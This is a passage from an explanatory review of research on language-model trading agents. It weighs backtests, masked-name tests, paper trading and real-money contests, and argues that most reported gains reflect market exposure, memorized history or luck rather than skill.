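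Many published agents beat the market in their developers' tests, but those tests rarely meet the standards described so far. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies, chosen to cover the main designs and not as a statistical sample. No study fully reported how it dealt with the model's memory, trading costs, or the choice of stocks or settings, and Xu and colleagues found none that corrected for the number of configurations tried. Of ten studies with real prices and clear dates, eight had no continuous test of a year or longer. FinMem is a well-known agent that stores past events in a layered memory. Its developers chose the risk setting with the highest return in the test period, which made the test in-sample.

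The weakest evidence is a simulation over a period whose events the model may have memorized from its training text. A simulation after the training cutoff is stronger, live trading with imaginary money (paper trading) is stronger still, and live trading with real money is the strongest. But the stronger kinds of evidence have much shorter records. Simulations cover up to twenty years, while some real-money contests have lasted only a few weeks.

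### Two published agents over twenty years

Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, re-ran FinMem and a second agent, FinAgent, which adds tools and chart reading. They started with four of the stocks on which FinMem's developers had reported success, over the same six months, from October 2022 to April 2023. The table shows total returns over that period.

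| Stock | Buy-and-hold | FinMem as first reported | FinMem re-run with GPT-4o-mini | FinMem re-run with GPT-4o | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | −20.5% | 61.8% | 19.9% | 5.3% | no trades |
| Netflix | 43.1% | 36.4% | 32.5% | 16.2% | 41.2% |
| Amazon | −13.3% | 4.9% | 2.8% | −20.1% | −6.1% |
| Microsoft | 21.2% | 23.3% | −7.1% | 12.8% | 21.4% |

With GPT-4o-mini, FinMem beat buy-and-hold on the two stocks that fell and trailed it on the two that rose. Switching to GPT-4o changed the result by 14 to 23 percentage points on each stock, which suggests how much the outcome of six months of trading in one stock depends on chance.

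Li and colleagues then tested the same four stocks from 2004, or whenever their data began, to the start of 2024. The agents earned more than buy-and-hold only on Tesla, where FinMem returned 42.2% a year, FinAgent 38.6% and buy-and-hold 37.8%. Neither agent's lead over buy-and-hold was statistically significant. On Netflix, buy-and-hold earned 23.9% a year and FinMem 12.6%.

These four companies became famous because their shares did well, so Li and colleagues also ran a test that didn't choose stocks with hindsight. For each period, a selection rule picked stocks from the companies in the S&P 500 at the time, including some that later left the market. One rule picked five at random and another picked recent winners. Each strategy traded each stock separately, and the table shows the average results. ARIMA is a traditional statistical method that forecasts a series from its own recent values.

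| Strategy | Random stocks: annual return | Random stocks: Sharpe ratio | Recent winners: annual return | Recent winners: Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold | 6.7% | 0.32 | 9.9% | 0.38 |
| ARIMA | 6.9% | 0.26 | 13.3% | 0.54 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | 3.6% | 0.03 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 14.0% | 0.10 |

A third rule picked stocks with low volatility. There, buy-and-hold had a Sharpe ratio of 0.70 and FinAgent 0.24.

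FinAgent's 14.0% on recent winners is the best result for a language model here. Its alpha against the market was 6.6% a year, but with a p-value of 0.35, it can't be distinguished from luck. FinMem's alphas were slightly negative. It also traded far more than FinAgent and lost five to nine times as large a share of its money to commissions.

Low market exposure explains part of the gap to buy-and-hold. FinMem had a β of 0.52 on recent winners and 0.20 on low-volatility stocks, while FinAgent's β was 0.76 and 0.35 on the same groups. Agents with so little exposure would earn less than the market in most years even if they traded sensibly.

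Li and colleagues conclude that the agents were too cautious in rising markets and too bold in falling ones. They call a calendar year rising if the S&P 500 gained at least 20% and falling if it lost at least 20%. In rising years, buy-and-hold had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.61, FinAgent 0.12 and FinMem −0.19. In falling years, the ratios were −0.28, −0.38 and −0.97, respectively.

The evidence for excessive boldness is weak. The index lost 20% or more in only one calendar year of this period, 2008, and narrowly missed the threshold in 2022. Negative Sharpe ratios are also hard to interpret. An agent that loses 10% with a volatility of 10% has a ratio of −1, while one that loses 20% with a volatility of 40% has a better ratio, −0.5, despite losing twice as much. The evidence on rising markets is better, but caution alone can't explain those results. Keeping a constant share in cash leaves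 the Sharpe ratio unchanged, so the agents must also have been in the market at the wrong times.

The wider result, that neither agent reliably beat buy-and-hold, is more convincing because the models' training text covered most of the test period, and any memory of it should have helped them. But the study tested only two agents, both built on models that are now old.

### JPMorgan's allocation agents

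Strategists at JPMorgan got a more favourable result in July 2026 from agents that divide money between stocks and bonds. The agents use models from OpenAI and Anthropic to classify the state of the economy, for example as stagflation, and then choose an allocation, according to EMARKETER's *JPMorgan’s AI agents outperformed traditional investment portfolios in a simulation*. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Says Its AI Investors Beat Traditional Portfolios in Tests* reports that all eight agents beat both a portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds and the bank's own rule-based model. Over twenty simulated years, the best agent earned 0.7 percentage points a year more than the 60/40 portfolio, with lower volatility, according to 李's *AI基金经理更厉害？* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

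Luck could easily produce a lead of that size. If the difference between the agent's return and the portfolio's had a volatility of 4% a year, its twenty-year average would have a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. The best of eight independent agents with no skill would then lead by about 1.3 points on average. All eight would be less likely to win by luck, but agents that share similar models and the same history tend to make the same decisions, so their results aren't eight independent pieces of evidence.

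Holding more stocks on average could also explain the gain. If stocks beat bonds by 5 points a year, keeping 74% in stocks instead of 60% would add 0.7 points. The lower volatility makes this explanation less likely, though an agent could hold more stocks on average and still reduce volatility by selling before turbulent periods.

Memory is the more serious problem, because an agent that knows about one crash can do well without any other skill. If it moves 30% of the portfolio from stocks to bonds before a single year in which stocks trail bonds by 40 points, that decision adds 12 points, or 0.6 points a year over twenty years. Shaw (2026) writes in *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried* that the researchers could not rule out that the systems had in effect cheated. The strategists themselves warned against treating the simulations as proof and were wary of handing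 allocation decisions to an agent.

### Chinese stocks with names and dates hidden

Masking company names and dates is one way to limit how much a model can rely on memory. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, gave ten models price data for the 300 large Chinese companies in the CSI 300 index from January 2024 to April 2026. They replaced company names with labels such as "asset_0006" and dates with day numbers, in both the prompts and the results of the models' research tools. Orders went through at the next day's opening price, with costs of 0.05% on purchases and 0.15% on sales.

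The masking seems to have worked well. When Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify 200 masked examples, the best model included the right stock among its five guesses 10.2% of the time. No model got both the stock and the approximate date right in more than 1.5% of cases. One model had justified purchases with descriptions such as "liquor leader" when it could see real names, although its data contained only prices. Once the names were hidden, it cited only figures such as recent returns and volatility.

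Five of the ten models beat the index. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues split each day's return into a part common to all the stocks, a part from nine styles (such as a preference for volatile stocks or recent winners), and a remainder from choosing individual stocks.

| Model | Total return | From the market | From styles | From choosing stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3% | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 |
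| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 61.0% | 42.5 | 15.5 | −4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 35.0 | 16.6 | 0.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.3% | 29.6 | 26.4 | −7.4 |
| *CSI 300 index* | 36.9% | – | – | – |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 21.9% | 29.5 | 17.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3% | 38.3 | 23.6 | −38.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.4% | 38.5 | 23.1 | −43.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | 39.5 | 27.5 | −61.9 |
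| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | 32.1 | 22.0 | −77.8 |

The parts do not add up to the total returns, because the totals are compounded medians of several runs while the parts are averages. For GPT-5.5 the parts add up to only 36.9 points, which suggests its runs varied a lot.

Qwen3.6-Plus earned 48 points more than the index, but its excess return was very volatile, so its annual information ratio was only 0.48. Over two and a quarter years, this ratio has a standard error of about 0.66, and the best of ten independent models with no skill would have a ratio of about 1.0 on average. Luck in picking the best of ten could therefore explain the whole lead.

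The split shows that its gain over the index came from styles. Every model gained at least 11 points from styles, including those that lost money overall, so the models probably all favored styles that happened to do well in this period. A longer test would show whether they are also skilled at choosing styles, changing them at the right times.

Heavy trading may account for some of the losses. The four worst models traded 73 to 101 times their wealth a year, while the five that beat the index traded 14 to 44 times. If turnover counts both purchases and sales, Kimi-K2.6's annual turnover of 85 times its wealth would cost about 8.5% of wealth a year.

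Zhu and colleagues also trained 18 conventional forecasting models on earlier data and tested them in the same way. The best of them returned 86.6%, about the same as Qwen3.6-Plus, but its Sharpe ratio was 2.02, compared with 1.13 for Qwen3.6-Plus. Picking the best of 18 models inflates that result, but LightGBM, a standard decision-tree program, returned 66.2% with a Sharpe ratio of 1.29.

### StockBench: four months after the cutoff

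A test that starts after the training cutoff needs no masking. *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had 13 models trade 20 large US stocks from 3 March to 30 June 2025. Each model started with $100,000 in cash, read prices, company data and news every day, and could buy or sell at the opening price with no trading costs. The benchmark was an equal holding of all 20 stocks, bought at the start. The results are averages of three runs per model.

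| Portfolio | Return | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Think | 2.5% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-235B-Ins | 2.4% | 11.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 2.3% | 13.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.2% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Think | 2.1% | 13.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 1.9% | 11.8% |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.9% | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.1% | 14.1% |
| *Equal-weight buy-and-hold* | 0.4% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.3% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.2% | 13.9% |
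| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% | 14.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.9% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −2.8% | 14.4% |

According to the abstract, most models struggle to beat buy-and-hold, but eight of the 13 earned more than it did. The differences are too small to show whether most models do better or worse. Even if the difference between a model's return and buy-and-hold's had a volatility of only 5% a year, its standard error over four months would be nearly 3 percentage points, which is more than the largest lead of 2.1 points before trading costs.

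All the agents had smaller falls than the benchmark, but holding some cash would achieve this without any skill. An investor with 75% in the same stocks and the rest in cash would have had a largest fall of about 11%, similar to the best model's.

In two other periods, every agent did worse than buy-and-hold when the market fell (January to April 2025) and better when it rose (May to August). This is surprising because holding cash would have had the opposite effect. A preference for riskier stocks might explain the pattern, and Zhu and colleagues found that language models favour volatile stocks. GPT-OSS-120B ranked last in the first of these periods and first in the second, so a ranking from one period does little to predict the next.

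Chen and colleagues conclude from another experiment that news and company data help the agents. Removing the news lowered Kimi-K2's return from 1.9% to 1.4%, and removing the company data as well lowered it to 0.6%. But repeated runs of Kimi-K2 with all the information had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so these drops could be due to chance.

### Newer models in rising and falling markets

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) is the most thorough test of newer models. Wang ran six models from four companies on 56 large US stocks in three very different markets (2020, 2022 and January to November 2026). The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Each could hold up to ten stocks and changed its portfolio once a week, with realistic costs. The models may remember 2020 and 2022, and some have cutoffs in 2026,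 so Wang ran each period both with real names and with names and dates hidden.

Wang also accounted for when the news was published. Many simulations match headlines to prices by date, which lets an agent trade at the 4 p.m. close on news from that evening. A simple rule that bought after good company news and sold short after bad news earned 0.32% a trade when Wang matched headlines this way. It lost 0.07% a trade when it could trade only at the next opening price after publication.

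The next table compares the runs with hidden names to simple holdings. The last column shows what an investor would have earned, excluding interest on cash, by keeping the agents' average share of wealth in all 56 stocks throughout.

| Period | S&P 500 fund | All 56 stocks equally | Average agent run | Average share in stocks | Same share held constantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2026 | 12.1% | 11.4% | 5.5% | 57% | 6.5% |
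| 2022 | −18.6% | −12.4% | −4.0% | 44% | −5.5% |
| 2020 | 17.2% | 40.1% | 8.9% | 49% | 19.6% |

Low exposure explains most of the agents' results in 2022 and 2026. The agents lost less than the index in 2022, but an investor could have got nearly the same result by keeping a little over half their money in cash, so the smaller losses are not good evidence of skill at controlling risk.

Bad timing also lost the agents a lot of money in 2020. On average, they had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after much of the recovery. This fits Li and colleagues' account of agents that miss rising markets, but the evidence again comes from a single crash.

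None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha after Wang controlled for the market, company size, growth stocks and momentum. That is weak evidence about any one run, because an alpha measured over a year had a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The average alpha across all runs is more informative: it was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because all the runs come from the same three periods.

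Wang also replaced the stock in each of the agents' 9,101 trades with a random stock from the same industry group on the same day. If the agents had no skill, their choices would rank at the 50th percentile on average, and they ranked at the 54th. In a similar comparison of whole portfolios, the agents ranked at the 48th. This test gives a more precise answer than one annual return because it uses hundreds of decisions per run, and it removes any benefit from holding more stocks.

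All five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy stocks with good headlines, but good headlines had almost no relation to returns over the following week. Two of the models did about as well when Wang removed the headlines or swapped them between companies. Removing the headlines changed these two models' return by −0.3 points on average, with an interval from −3.4 to 2.7.

Wang reports that a simple trend-following rule beat every agent in 2020 and 2026, returning 67% and 19%. But it was the best of five simple rules, and the other four earned less than the index fund in 2026. The agents' failure to beat buy-and-hold is better evidence against them than their failure to beat a rule known to be the best only in hindsight.

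Chance also had a large effect on individual runs. Two runs of the same model in the same period, differing only in a random starting value, ended 5.2 points apart on average. By comparison, the best and worst models in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. Telling GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% in cash in uncertain markets cut its share in stocks by 30 points. A leaderboard of returns may therefore mostly reflect how much risk each developer's prompt allows.

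### Live prices with imaginary money

In paper trading, a language model cannot have memorized the test period because the prices are not yet known. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a paper-trading account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, compared with 14.4% for an S&P 500 fund. But the account ran on fixed fallback rules instead of the system's language models, so its gain is not evidence that a language model can trade.

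The gain is not strong evidence for the rules either. The account led the index fund by 20 points, but if that lead had a volatility of 25% a year, its standard error over these five and a half months would be 17 points. The account also fell further from its peak than the index fund did. The versions with language models ran only in simulations on past data, where letting the system decide how much cash to hold gave about the same return as holding a constant share in cash.

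*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger record, from a company that operates trading agents. It covers more than 500 agents that users created between June and August 2026, most of them running a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.7. The agents traded perpetual futures, which are contracts without an end date that follow the price of an asset such as a cryptocurrency. A few traded with real money, but most had imaginary accounts of $10,000.

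The agents lost money. Over four days in August, they profited on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of human traders on the same exchange. Over a week, 15% of the agents' accounts made money, compared with 53% of the humans'. The simulation favoured the agents because it left out the effect of their orders on prices and the regular payments that holders of these contracts make or receive.

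This comparison is less conclusive than it appears. If all 353 agent trades were independent, the gap in success rates would be more than three standard errors. But trades on the same day depend on the same market, and Barton and colleagues estimate that ignoring this makes intervals about 2.5 times too narrow. Correcting for it reduces the gap to about 1.4 standard errors. The agents also bet on rising prices in 78% of their trades, compared with 60% for the humans, so a few days of falling prices could explain part of the gap. The human traders came from the exchange's leaderboard, so they may not represent ordinary users.

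The agents typically borrowed enough to hold positions worth five times the money they put up, whether the asset's price was steady or extremely volatile. When losses had used up most of the money behind a position, the simulation closed it automatically. This happened to 3.2% of positions, which caused 74% of the gross losses. The real exchange would have closed them sooner. A fixed rule that sold after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% per position, though the trades would still have lost money.

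To test whether a stronger model would trade better, Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded situations with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and two versions of Qwen3.7. All three models' decisions fell short of the best available ones by 2.63% to 2.64%, although Claude Fable 5 cost about 25 times as much to run as the cheaper Qwen model. The situations came from only seven days and involved short-term trades, where there may be little for any model to predict. The replay doesn't show whether a stronger model would be better at choosing investments to hold for a year.

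### Trading with real money

Barton and colleagues also report on an earlier system in which 3,505 accounts traded real money for 21 days in early 2026. Each account had its own agent, all using the same Qwen model to trade twelve memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies based on internet jokes. The median account ended with 49% of its starting value, and 16% of accounts made a profit. Users as a group withdrew 92% of the cryptocurrency they had deposited, so the accounts together lost a much smaller share of their value than the median account did.

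Each swap carried a 2.3% fee, so an agent that moved all its wealth thirty times would lose half of it to fees alone. The system also eliminated the weakest coin at intervals. Without a comparison with holding the same coins, we can't tell how much the agents' choices contributed to the losses.

Thousands of accounts also provide less evidence than thousands of independent investors would, because copies of one model that read the same market data tend to make similar trades. During one hour, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same coin.

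The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, in which the research company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures in autumn 2025. The first season lasted just over two weeks. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, Nof1 asks whether a model with minimal guidance can trade systematically without special training. The final balances come from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

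| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | 22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

The models lost 30% on average. DeepSeek was up 46% at one point, according to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*, so stopping the contest earlier would have produced a different winner and a much more impressive result.

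A sixteen-day contest is too short to identify a skilled trader. An annual Sharpe ratio measured over that period has a standard error of about 4.8. If borrowing raised the volatility of the models' accounts to 100% a year, their sixteen-day returns would have a standard deviation of about 21%. The best of six independent traders with no skill would then gain about 27% on average, more than Qwen3 Max gained.

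Such a contest can still reveal dangerous risk-taking. An account that loses more than half its money in two weeks is unsuitable for most investors, whether the losses came from bad decisions or from bad luck combined with heavy borrowing. Real trading also exposes problems that a simulation may leave out, such as failed orders and fees.

Nof1 later started another season with $320,000, two new models and US stocks. ForkLog reported in *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* that Gemini 3 Pro led after the first day with a profit of more than $500. More money and more competitions will make the contest more realistic, but telling skill from luck would still take years.
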